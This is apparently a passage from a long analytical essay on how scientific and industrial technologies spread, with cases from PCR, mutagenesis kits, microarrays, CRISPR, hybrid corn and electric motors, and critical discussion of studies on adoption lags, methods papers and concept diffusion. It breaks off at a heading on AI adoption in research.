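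Citations also stop tracking use once a method becomes standard. The number of papers citing PCR first fell in 1992, the year Roche relaxed its terms. Fore and colleagues take the lack of a surge that year as a sign that the old terms had not unduly restricted access. But the market for PCR was growing rapidly in the early 1990s, so use was almost certainly still rising when citations began to fall. Biologists had probably stopped citing the original papers because every reader knew what PCR was. If so, the citation count could have missed a surge in use that year.

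Prices show better where the patents mattered. Complaints at a 1996 workshop centred on the cost of Taq, and in 2001 the geneticist Maynard Olson said that researchers would do much more genotyping (testing DNA for known variants) if the enzyme cost a penny. When the first core patent expired in 2005, industry experts expected growth in environmental research and diagnostics, where people test large numbers of samples. Licensing probably did little to stop an ordinary laboratory from adopting PCR, but it limited how much projects with thousands of reactions could use it. The outcome also depended on Roche tolerating infringement by academics, so PCR is weak evidence of what happens when a patent's owner sues everyone.

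### Kits and their first buyers

Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Michael Smith, who had developed site-directed mutagenesis in the 1970s. Researchers use this technique to change DNA at a chosen point and see how the change affects the protein. For years it was slow and often failed. Published protocols suited their authors' own laboratories, and other laboratories had to adapt them by trial and error.

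Companies began to sell mutagenesis kits in 1988, with measured reagents and step-by-step instructions. By 1997, 15 kits had been released. Hu and McLoughlin argue in *The evolution of technology and emergence of a new market niche* that kits made the technique routine. They collected 24,310 papers on it from 1975 to 1998 and found that 2,241, about 9 per cent, cited a kit. This figure understates the role of kits, since the total includes papers from before 1988 and some users may not have named the product. Even so, many laboratories evidently continued without them. Some scientists complained of an "over-reliance-on-kit syndrome".

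Hu and Van den Bulte (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Status Effects in New Product Adoption*, found that scientists in the middle of the status hierarchy were the first to adopt mutagenesis kits. They studied when 8,259 life scientists started to use the kits between 1988 and 1997, and measured status by citations and position in the network of collaborators. *Mid-Level Scientists Most Likely to Use New Research Tools* (INFORMS, 2014) reports that the odds of starting to use a kit were about 50 per cent higher for scientists ranked 30 to 40 per cent from the top in citations than for those in the bottom tenth, and about twice as high as for those in the top tenth.

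Middle-ranking scientists were also easier to influence. When one more of their past collaborators adopted a kit, the odds that they would follow were about twice those of scientists at either extreme. The most eminent scientists had the greatest influence on others but were slow to adopt kits themselves.

Hu and Van den Bulte explain this by ambition and anxiety. People at the bottom do not expect a new product to improve their position much, and people at the top feel little need to improve theirs. Another possible reason is that leading laboratories already had staff skilled in mutagenesis, so a kit saved them less time. Both explanations fit the results and apply most naturally to products that replace skill. The first users of a tool that still demands a lot of skill may be quite different.

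### Microarrays

A DNA microarray is a small glass surface with thousands of spots of DNA, each matching a particular gene. A researcher labels genetic material from a cell with a fluorescent dye and washes it over the surface, where it sticks to the matching spots. The brightness of each spot shows how active that gene was, so one experiment can measure this for thousands of genes.

The Californian company Affymetrix made its DNA arrays with light and masks, much as manufacturers make computer chips. Pat Brown's laboratory at Stanford University used a robot to deposit spots of DNA and published the plans for the machine online. In 1999 a laboratory could build its own for about $60,000. That year Brown taught a course at Cold Spring Harbor that attracted eight times as many applicants as it could accept. Sixteen people paid $1,955 each to learn to build and use the machine, and four paid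 another $30,000 to take one home.

Lenoir and Giannella (2006), in *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*, examined 130 papers on microarrays from before 1999. Stanford appeared 42 times among the authors' affiliations, Affymetrix 41 times and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) 22 times. Nearly all other organisations appeared fewer than ten times. The first users were mostly the inventors and their collaborators, who could get the equipment and the advice. The NIH helped the technology spread beyond this group by paying for workshops and giving institutions grants to buy it.

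Lenoir and Giannella also counted citations to the 130 papers. They counted by the citing paper's field, so a citing paper in two fields counts twice.

| Year | Citations to early microarray papers |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 6 |
| 1995 | 51 |
| 1997 | 462 |
| 1999 | 2,285 |
| 2002 | 3,830 |
| 2005 | 3,010 |

Fields started at different times. By the end of 1999, genetics had produced about a quarter of the citations it would produce up to 2005, surgery about 5 per cent and statistics less than 3 per cent. Statisticians became interested when biologists had large amounts of data to analyse.

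Citations declined after 2002 because researchers had moved on to citing newer papers, not because they were giving up microarrays. By May 2015, a search of the medical database PubMed found more than 80,000 publications on microarrays, according to *Genomic-Wide Analysis with Microarrays in Human Oncology*. The real replacement was RNA sequencing, which reads genetic messages directly and can detect ones that nobody has put on an array. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Alzheimer’s Disease Using Microarray Gene Expression Data* describes microarrays as largely superseded but still used in many laboratories.

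### CRISPR

CRISPR, a method of editing genes, required much less from its users. It uses a protein, usually Cas9, that cuts DNA where the sequence matches a short piece of guide RNA. Researchers using the two main earlier methods had to engineer a new protein for every target, but CRISPR users keep the same protein and change only the guide, which most molecular biology laboratories already had the skills to do.

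They could also get the materials easily. Addgene, a non-profit repository in Massachusetts, collects plasmids (small rings of DNA like pBR322) from scientists and sends them to other laboratories. Some of the first CRISPR groups deposited theirs before publication so that their papers could include the order numbers, as Joanne Kamens of Addgene recalls in *Accelerating research through reagent repositories*. Patent disputes have complicated commercial use of CRISPR, but universities, government laboratories and other non-profits could order the plasmids as soon as the papers appeared.

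Addgene had 28 CRISPR plasmids in 2012. By January 2018 it had sent out more than 100,000 copies to 3,400 laboratories, according to its associate director Caroline LaManna. *The Expanding Dissemination and Distribution Patterns of Diverse CRISPR Plasmids by Addgene* (Pyhtila, Kasowitz and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250,000 requests by the end of 2022. Requests reached 326,557 by the end of 2025. These totals may not have been counted in the same way.

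Yearly requests grew until 2018 and then levelled off. Pyhtila and colleagues could not tell whether the pandemic had interrupted growth or the technology was maturing. Shepard finds in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats* that requests were still steady in 2025, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. Shepard argues that CRISPR is now a mature technology.

Plasmid requests are also an imperfect measure of use. A laboratory can grow a plasmid in bacteria for years after a single order, so use can rise while requests stay level. The more demanding forms of CRISPR were still spreading in 2022. Requests for pooled libraries, which contain many different plasmids for testing large numbers of genes at once, had increased steadily since 2014. These libraries cost more and require DNA sequencing to interpret the results.

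Leydesdorff and Rafols (2010), in *The Local Emergence and Global Diffusion of Research Technologies*, found 27,946 papers from 1998 to 2009 on RNA interference, an earlier way to switch off chosen genes. The yearly count followed an S-curve, growing slowly until 2002, then fast until 2007, and levelling off in the last two years.

| Method | First paper | What the yearly series counts | Growth ended | Years |
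|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 1985 | Papers citing the original publications | 1991 | 6 |
| Microarrays | 1991 | Citations to 130 early papers | 2002 | 11 |
| RNA interference | 1998 | Papers on the subject | about 2008 | about 10 |
| CRISPR | 2012 | Requests for plasmids | 2018 | 6 |

The intervals give only a rough comparison of speed, because each series counts something different. Microarrays also look slower to spread than they were, because their interval starts with the 1991 paper, which described an array of protein fragments. Affymetrix's first DNA chip came in 1994, only eight years before the peak.

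## How economists measured adoption, 1957 to the 2010s

Comparisons of adoption speed are more reliable when they follow one technology through many places, as Zvi Griliches did in his 1957 study of hybrid corn. Government statistics gave the percentage of corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed in each state and year. Griliches fitted a separate logistic curve to the figures for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He chose each curve's ceiling, the level at which it flattens, by trying different values on special graph paper until the points roughly formed a straight line by eye. He then fitted the line to the years when adoption was between 5 and 95 per cent of that ceiling.

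The table gives his results for six states. The times in the fourth column follow from the slopes.

| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Slope (b) | Years from 10 to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Pennsylvania | 1939 | 0.48 | 9.2 | 95% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |
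| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia started adopting hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa, and adoption then took twice as long. Griliches wanted to know how much of the difference was due to the farmers.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa and the South

To make hybrid seed, a breeder first pollinates corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and keeps the best. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. G. H. Shull suggested the method in 1908. At first the seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents, so it was scarce, expensive and often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station solved these problems by proposing to cross two hybrids.

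Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing. Even after Jones's solution, breeders had to produce varieties suited to Georgia's growing season, insects and diseases before farmers there had anything to plant. Good hybrids reached farmers in the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region around Iowa and Illinois, in the early 1930s, but began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Most of Georgia's 12-year delay therefore happened before its farmers had a hybrid worth planting.

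Griliches used the 10 per cent date as his measure of when good seed became available. He checked it against the date when hybrids first clearly outperformed ordinary corn in official yield tests for each area. The areas fell in nearly the same order on both measures (rank correlation 0.93), and the 10 per cent date came about two years later on average.

Seed companies reached the South late partly because they expected to earn less there. In the Corn Belt, salesmen visited individual farms and sold almost 90 per cent of the seed. Southern farms were more isolated and grew less corn, which made such visits too expensive. Public experiment stations in much of the South also produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s.

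The companies' choices are hard to distinguish from simple geographical spread, since corn land became sparser with distance from the Corn Belt. But commercial production began in the Midwest, where there were more customers, even though the breakthroughs had come on the East Coast. A corner of south-eastern Pennsylvania also adopted hybrids before the surrounding districts, which had less corn.

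Once seed was available, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so a farmer who had been getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one who had been getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. Farmers with more acres of corn gained more in total. Earlier yields and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in slopes between states and about 70 per cent of the variation in ceilings.

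These results are good evidence that profit mattered, but they do not rule out other causes. "Poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated in the United States," Griliches wrote in 1960, so slow adoption in the South could also have reflected poverty or less schooling. But he pointed out that hybrids also spread slowly on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where the land was poor for corn but the people were not especially poor. He had no data on advertising, which may well have been heaviest where farmers had most to gain. His theory is also difficult to refute, because he predicted that any apparent exception would turn out, on closer study, to have been less profitable than it looked.

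### Electric motors in American factories

Farmers could sow hybrid seed in the same fields as before, but factory owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors. The economist Paul David made this need for redesign central to a 1990 article on why electrification took so long to raise productivity. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes him at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The last two columns are indexes for all American manufacturing, with 1879 as 100.

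| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

American factories first used electric motors in about 1883, so motors took more than 30 years to supply half the factories' power. Even this slightly overstates their progress, because the figures measure installed horsepower. A motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor shared by a group of machines needs to handle only the group's average load, plus a margin. Individual motors therefore often had five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor, without doing more work.

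Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories distributed power before and after electrification. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Electrification changed this arrangement in three stages:

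1. In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts as they were.
2. From the 1890s, many factories used several smaller motors, each of which turned a short shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" remained common into the 1920s.
3. With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Energy savings were a small part of the benefit. Group drive typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal than steam-driven shafts, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. The saving therefore cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

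Unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so materials didn't have to be carried as far. With no shafts in the way, they could also install overhead cranes in any part of the plant. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts, so new buildings could be lighter, and many had only one storey. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers who spoke at technical meetings were probably more successful than average, but even half that gain would have been far larger than the saving on coal.

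Some managers already understood this. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. But productivity surged only after 1919. David's main explanation is that replacing older factories that still worked was unprofitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design the new kind of factory for many industries and places.

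David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, and that firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been widespread. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital.

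Other widespread changes happened alongside electrification. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. The Ford Motor Company had also been open about how its assembly line worked, and other firms copied it. David and Wright argue that all these changes, including electrification, reinforced each other. This is plausible, but if so, it is impossible to say how much of the surge came from motors.

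### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the productivity paradox. David answered it in *Computer and Dynamo* (1990) by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's light bulb of 1879 as his own readers were from the first memory chips and microprocessors of 1969 and 1970. Electric motors had not yet done much for productivity by 1900 either.

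Computers were still scarce when people began to worry about the paradox. David and Wright cite estimates that office and computing machines provided at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14 per cent in 1990. They thought the comparison with electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge must follow, or when. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that David looked prescient. But the timing is weak support for the analogy, because a comparison with a 40-year process would have fitted a revival in almost any decade.

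A more general explanation of the paradox is that statisticians miss part of what firms invest in computing. They count a computer as an investment, but when a firm's staff spend months reorganising their work around it, statisticians record the wages and usually no new asset. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its old level.

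Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them instead redesign the firm's work around a new machine. From the third year, all 100 make goods again, and each makes 1.2 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if the redesign counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
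| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last column values the redesign at its cost, ten units a year. During the redesign, measured productivity falls by 10 per cent even though nobody is working less effectively. Afterwards, the official figures overstate productivity growth, because the firm now uses an asset that cost 20 units and statisticians do not count it among the inputs. If interest and wear on that asset amount to 4 units a year, total inputs have risen from 100 to 104, and output per unit of input has grown by about 15 per cent rather than the official 20.

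A firm that wasted its money on a useless machine would have the same figures in years 1 and 2, so anyone who uses the J-curve to explain a slowdown needs separate evidence of what firms spend on training and reorganisation, and of what that spending is worth. Electrification is also an uncertain example of the J-curve. Output per unit of capital fell for 40 years before it recovered in the 1920s, which looks like a J. But more than 40 per cent of the fall came between 1879 and 1889, when electric motors supplied less than 1 per cent of factory power, so something else must have started it.

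### Adoption lags across countries

Corn and motors are two cases, and economists chose to study them partly because their effects were so large. In the 2000s Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled data on many technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they cover 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and find that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

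The 45 years is an estimate from a model, because nobody recorded when each technology first reached each country. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains the method. The model treats each technology as a series of improved versions. The first few versions a country adopts add a lot to productivity, and later ones add less, so use of the technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Comin and Hobijn estimate when the technology arrived from how sharply the country's usage curve bends, after allowing for the growth of its economy. This gave precise and plausible dates for about two thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

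In that version the average lag was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18 per cent, so knowing the technology would help a forecaster more than knowing the country.

Lags for recent technologies could look shorter than they are, because slow cases take time to appear. A paper published in 2010 could not include a 60-year lag for a technology invented in 1980. Early studies of X-ray injuries similarly missed the cancers that took longest to develop. This problem matters much less for nineteenth-century inventions, and Comin and Hobijn find that lags were shortening throughout the two centuries, including long before digital technology.

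A technology can arrive without being widely used, as the X-ray machine at Pennsylvania Hospital showed. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated arrival from intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared countries' curves for measures such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. A curve with the usual shape but further to the right means that telephones arrived later in that country. A lower curve means that the country uses fewer telephones than others with the same income, even long after they arrived.

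The average lag in this larger set was 42 years. Over time, lags shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones, narrowing the gap between them. But non-Western countries used a technology on average about half as intensively as Western ones (a group that here includes Japan), and this difference in intensity was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the adoption trends reproduce about three quarters of the increase in the model. Later arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth. Griliches had feared a similar divergence within the United States, because hybrid corn reached good farmland first, spread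 faster there and added more to each farm's income.

The figures for intensity are less useful for identifying causes. A low curve for cars could result from bad roads, high taxes, lack of credit or resistance from a rival industry, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to separate these causes or explain why the gap widened.

### Doubts about general-purpose technologies

David treated both computers and dynamos as general-purpose technologies when he compared them. In the 1990s other economists added many more to the class. David and Wright describe a list by Richard Lipsey, Cliff Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw that runs from the waterwheel and the steam engine to lasers and the internet, and includes ways of organising work, such as mass production. Nathan Rosenberg proposed adding the discipline of chemical engineering.

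David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some items on the list were parts of larger breakthroughs. The criteria for membership, such as wide use and room for improvement, are matters of degree with no agreed thresholds. A laser and a steam engine can both qualify even if they spread at very different speeds and were delayed by different things.

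Economists also usually identify general purpose technologies in hindsight. DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, notes that most research on the subject studies technologies whose effects are already known. The sample therefore omits inventions that seemed equally promising but had little effect. If economists call a technology general purpose because it transformed the economy, the label cannot also explain why it did so.

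The economist Robert Gordon doubts that general-purpose technologies all have effects of similar size. In 2000 he argued that surfing the internet had raised living standards far less than electric light, cars or indoor plumbing. If he is right, a new technology could meet every criterion for a general-purpose technology and still raise productivity much less than electricity did.

Factory electrification fits the idea well. David and Wright found that British manufacturing had a similar surge between the wars, although Britain's economy was in much worse condition than America's. Output rose relative to capital in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. Britain started electrifying later than the United States but then did it faster, because it could adopt methods that Americans had already worked out. The length of the delay differed even between two industrial countries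 adopting the same technology.

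## Whether research tools now produce results sooner but travel less far

Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner than before, but the gap in how intensively countries used them had widened. Something similar may be happening to research tools. Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, who studies how science works, finds that major discoveries now come much sooner after the tools that made them possible. Berkes and Gaetani find that new biomedical ideas spread less far from the field where they started. Researchers also seem to publish many more papers about methods than they did in 1980. But none of this work follows a fixed set of tools from invention to wide use, so the findings are hard to combine.

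### From tool to discovery

In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Krauss gives the average gap between a new tool and a major discovery that depended on it. The last figure is presumably for discoveries since 2000.

| Period | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1800s | 30 years |
| First half of the 1900s | 21 years |
| Second half of the 1900s | 10 years |
| Most recent | 6 years |

The data cover 761 discoveries, including all 533 that won Nobel Prizes up to 2022 and others from textbooks and encyclopedias, according to a summary by the careers website AcademicJobs. According to the same summary, 51 per cent of discoveries after 1975 came within four years of the tool. The typical recent gap is therefore shorter than the average, because a few long gaps raise the average.

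Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, asks how long a new tool takes to lead to a discovery. He starts with the paper that reported each discovery and records whether it relied on a new tool, so he almost certainly measures the gap backward from the discovery rather than forward from the tool.

Counting forward from a tool to the discoveries it led to would make recent tools look fast, because the discoveries that take longer would not have happened yet. Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags have the same problem. Counting back from a discovery to the tool avoids this, because every discovery in the data has already happened. But it leaves out tools that never led to a major discovery, so the average can't be used to predict how long a new tool will take to produce one.

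Counting back also requires choosing a tool, because most discoveries depend on several. Kendrew's group had its first model of myoglobin in 1957. That was 45 years after Laue's experiment, 21 years after chemists published the heavy-atom method and 3 years after Perutz showed that the method worked on a protein. Krauss counts a tool as new if researchers had developed it recently and were applying it to the problem for the first time. This definition favours the newest tool, which partly explains the short gaps in the data.

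A growing stock of tools could produce the whole trend. Suppose each discovery depends on n tools, and each tool is equally likely to be any age up to 60 years. The newest tool is then on average 60/(n + 1) years old, which is 30 years with one tool, 20 with two, 10 with five and 6 with nine. These are almost exactly Krauss's figures, although no tool in the example leads to a discovery any faster. The numbers in the example are chosen to fit, so they are not evidence that this happened. Some of the shortening is probably still real, since researchers can now buy instruments and kits that their predecessors had to build.

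Even a real fall in the gap would be weak evidence about how tools spread. According to AcademicJobs, the discoverers had invented the tool themselves in 25 per cent of the Nobel discoveries, and in another 28 per cent the tool was the discovery. The other 47 per cent involved a tool that someone else had made, so in more than half the cases no tool had to spread before the discovery.

### X-rays and luck

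Many accounts treat Röntgen's discovery of X-rays as an accident. *Scientific Creativity* lists X-rays and penicillin among the well-known examples of accidental discovery, and cites an analysis in which about 25 per cent of discoveries relied significantly on chance. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) gives a lower share, with about one in six major discoveries involving a reported lucky moment. The figures depend heavily on what counts as luck. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024) define serendipity as an accident plus the skill to use it, and say that its rate in science is unclear.

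Krauss argues that new tools explain most of these cases. Researchers discovered X-rays with a discharge tube, cells with an improved microscope, and the first planet outside the solar system with a new spectrograph. In his view, such discoveries come soon after the tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

X-rays fit the claim about other researchers well. *The Röntgen Ray*, an account from the period, describes how Heinrich Hertz and his assistant Philipp Lenard had been studying cathode rays (streams of electrons) in similar tubes, and how Lenard had built one with a thin aluminium window to let the rays out into the air. If Frost was right about classroom tubes, many physics teachers could have found X-rays too.

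If the tool was the discharge tube, the discovery of X-rays did not follow soon after it. A speaker quoted in *The Atlanta Society of Medicine* (1904) traced experiments with electric discharges in thin gas back to 1760, and William Crookes's report on his high-vacuum tubes to 1879. Röntgen's discovery in 1895 came 135 years after the first date and 16 years after the second, though only a few years after Lenard's window. The tube was necessary, but it does not explain why someone noticed the rays in 1895 rather than 1880.

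The same difficulty affects Krauss's broader theory that new tools drive science. In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), Krauss found that every major discovery in his data required sophisticated methods or instruments. His definition includes statistics and microscopes, so it is hard to imagine a modern discovery that would not qualify. To show that new tools cause discoveries, one would also need to know how often researchers with equally new tools found nothing important.

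### The rise of methods papers

In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) sorted 3,117,335 papers from 1980 to 2019 by whether their main contribution was a method. The share of methods papers rose from about 20 to 40 per cent, and it rose among rarely cited papers as well as famous ones.

To sort so many papers, they chose ten pairs of journals. One journal in each pair mostly publishes methods, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*, and the other publishes general research in the same field, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience*. A program learned from 180,454 titles and abstracts which words distinguished the two kinds. In tests, it was right 93.9 per cent of the time.

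Ordinary errors would not have created the rise. The test results imply that the program missed about 13 per cent of methods papers and wrongly included about 3 per cent of the others. After correcting for both errors, the rise is from about 20 to 44 per cent, rather than from 20 to 40.

It is less clear whether the program recognises what Krauss and colleagues mean by a methods paper. When they gave the same task to GPT-5, a large language model, with examples of each kind, its answers matched the journal labels only 63.7 per cent of the time. Their instructions may have been poor, or the labels may reflect a journal's style more than a paper's contribution. None of the ten pairs comes from clinical medicine, engineering or agriculture, although the study covers all three. An abstract from 2019 may also be full of words like "algorithm" and "software" even when the paper's main contribution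 is a finding.

The timing is also odd. Among the most cited 1 per cent of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988, then by 3.42 points a year until 1991. Krauss and colleagues suggest several causes, including cheap personal computers, statistical software, the Human Genome Project and the World Wide Web. But the genome project began in 1990 and the web in 1991, so neither can have started a surge in 1988.

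A change in the records could produce a similar jump. Web of Science, the main database Krauss and colleagues used, has abstracts for most papers only from about 1991, and an abstract gives the program many more words than a title does. They report that they excluded papers without abstracts and that fewer than 3 per cent of papers lacked an abstract, title or date, so the effect may be small. Their second database, Scopus, cannot be used to check this because its coverage is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s.

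If the rise is real, researchers now produce far more new methods, and that alone would make the newest tool behind a typical discovery younger. The count does not show how many people use those methods, because a technique that nobody else tries counts as much as PCR.

### How far new concepts spread

Berkes and Gaetani measured the spread of biomedical concepts in general, not only research tools. They searched PubMed abstracts for terms that were appearing for the first time and are listed in a standard medical thesaurus. Their main sample has 42,470 concepts introduced between 1980 and 2009. It includes research methods such as exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of a genome, as well as viruses, hormones and medical devices. The largest category is chemicals and drugs.

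They measured how broadly each concept spread as follows:

1. Collect the papers that used the concept within a year of its first appearance, and the later papers that used it within ten years.
2. Use a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that abstracts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Calculate the distance between every early paper b and every later paper a.
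4. Take the median of these distances.

If e(b) and e(a) are the two lists, treated as arrows in space, the distance is

$$d(b,a) = 1 - \frac{e(b)\cdot e(a)}{\|e(b)\|\,\|e(a)\|}$$

This is 0 when the arrows point the same way and grows as their directions diverge. Berkes and Gaetani give examples for a well-known 1996 paper on immunity in fruit flies.

| Text compared with the 1996 abstract | Distance |
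|---|---|
| The same abstract, rewritten in plainer language | 0.196 |
| Another paper on immunity in fruit flies | 0.334 |
| A paper on immunity in mammals | 0.575 |
| A paper from an unrelated area of biomedicine | 0.738 |

The median distance was about 0.06 lower for concepts introduced in 2009 than for those introduced in 1980. This drop is roughly half a standard deviation, and a quarter of the difference between the two immunity papers in the table. The whole distribution shifted, so a few unusually narrow concepts cannot explain the drop.

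Berkes and Gaetani ran a placebo test to check whether the distances had fallen because biomedical papers in general had become more alike. They replaced the papers that had adopted each concept with random papers from the same years and subject categories, and repeated this 12 times. The distances to the random papers rose slightly, so the fall was specific to the papers that used the concept.

The placebo test does not rule out every effect of wording. Rewriting the fruit-fly abstract without changing its content moved it by 0.196, more than three times the whole decline. If people who use a concept increasingly share its jargon, their abstracts will look closer together even when their problems are as different as before. The placebo test would not detect this, because random papers would not share that jargon.

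The growth of biomedicine could also contribute. Berkes and Gaetani compare concepts with similar numbers of users, but the literature was much larger by 2009, and a concept could gain a hundred users without leaving its own field. Abstracts, like citations, are a poor record of tools in routine use.

### Specialised language

Berkes and Gaetani blame part of the narrowing on how scientists write. In their model, the share of researchers who adopt an idea in a field at distance i from its origin is

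$$\Gamma(i) = \zeta - \lambda k^{\psi} a^{-\phi}\, i - \eta k a$$

Here k is the depth of prior knowledge behind the idea, a is how accessible the language is, and the other letters are positive constants. The middle term is how much outsiders fail to understand, which plainer language reduces. The last term is how much precision plainer language loses, which affects everyone, including specialists.

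Suppose k and ζ are 1, λ is 0.5, η is 0.1 and ϕ is 1. If the author makes the language more accessible by doubling a from 1 to 2, adoption falls from 90 to 80 per cent in the home field but rises from 40 to 55 per cent in the most distant field. Average adoption across all fields rises from 65 to 67.5 per cent. An author who cares mostly about colleagues in the same field will still prefer the technical version. As knowledge deepens, imprecision and technical language both reduce adoption more. If the loss from imprecision grows faster (ψ is below 1), authors choose more specialised language.

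Berkes and Gaetani measured an abstract's accessibility by the share of its words that appeared in at least 0.1 per cent of other abstracts that year. This share fell by about 4 percentage points between 1980 and 2009. Concepts introduced in more common words spread more broadly, even among concepts from the same subject and year.

Their best evidence compares different fields' use of the same concept. A field was more likely to adopt a concept if its papers already used the words in the concept's original abstracts. When this familiarity was one standard deviation higher, the chance that at least one paper in the field used the concept was more than 5 percentage points higher. This comparison removes differences in quality between concepts, but it does not prove that wording caused the adoption, because fields that share a vocabulary often share problems too.

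By their estimates, a fall of 4 percentage points in common words is associated with a fall of about 0.007 to 0.011 in distance, or 11 to 18 per cent of the 0.06 decline. Even if this relationship is entirely causal, language seems to explain only a small part of the decline.

### Early results and narrow use

Tools can produce discoveries sooner and still spread less widely, because a first discovery needs only one group with the right tool and the right problem. The gravitational-wave detector LIGO is an extreme case. Krauss dates both the expanded detector and its great discovery to 2015, so the gap between them is about zero. But LIGO consists of huge instruments thousands of kilometres apart, built to measure one kind of signal, and few other scientists could use such a detector.

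Randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, had the opposite history. Medicine had them by 1948, but according to Krauss, economists adopted them only in the early 2000s, when they changed what the field accepted as evidence. A count that stopped at the first important medical result would have left out this effect on economics.

Specialisation could produce both trends. A tool designed for a known problem may solve it quickly but be of little use elsewhere. If researchers also have many more methods to choose from, each may attract fewer users from other fields.

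Some tools have spread widely. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers had each made more than ten of those fields possible. These are broad families of tools, and most have had a century or more to spread, so they are weak evidence about how far a tool from the 2000s will spread.

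There may be no single kind of tool that now produces results sooner and also spreads less far, because the two studies covered different things. Krauss studied exceptional discoveries from all of science over several centuries, while Berkes and Gaetani studied mostly ordinary concepts from three decades of biomedicine. A proper test would start with a list of tools drawn up when they were new, including ones that later failed, and record when each tool first produced a major result and when each of the other fields began using it.

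## The adoption of AI in research, 2012 to 2026

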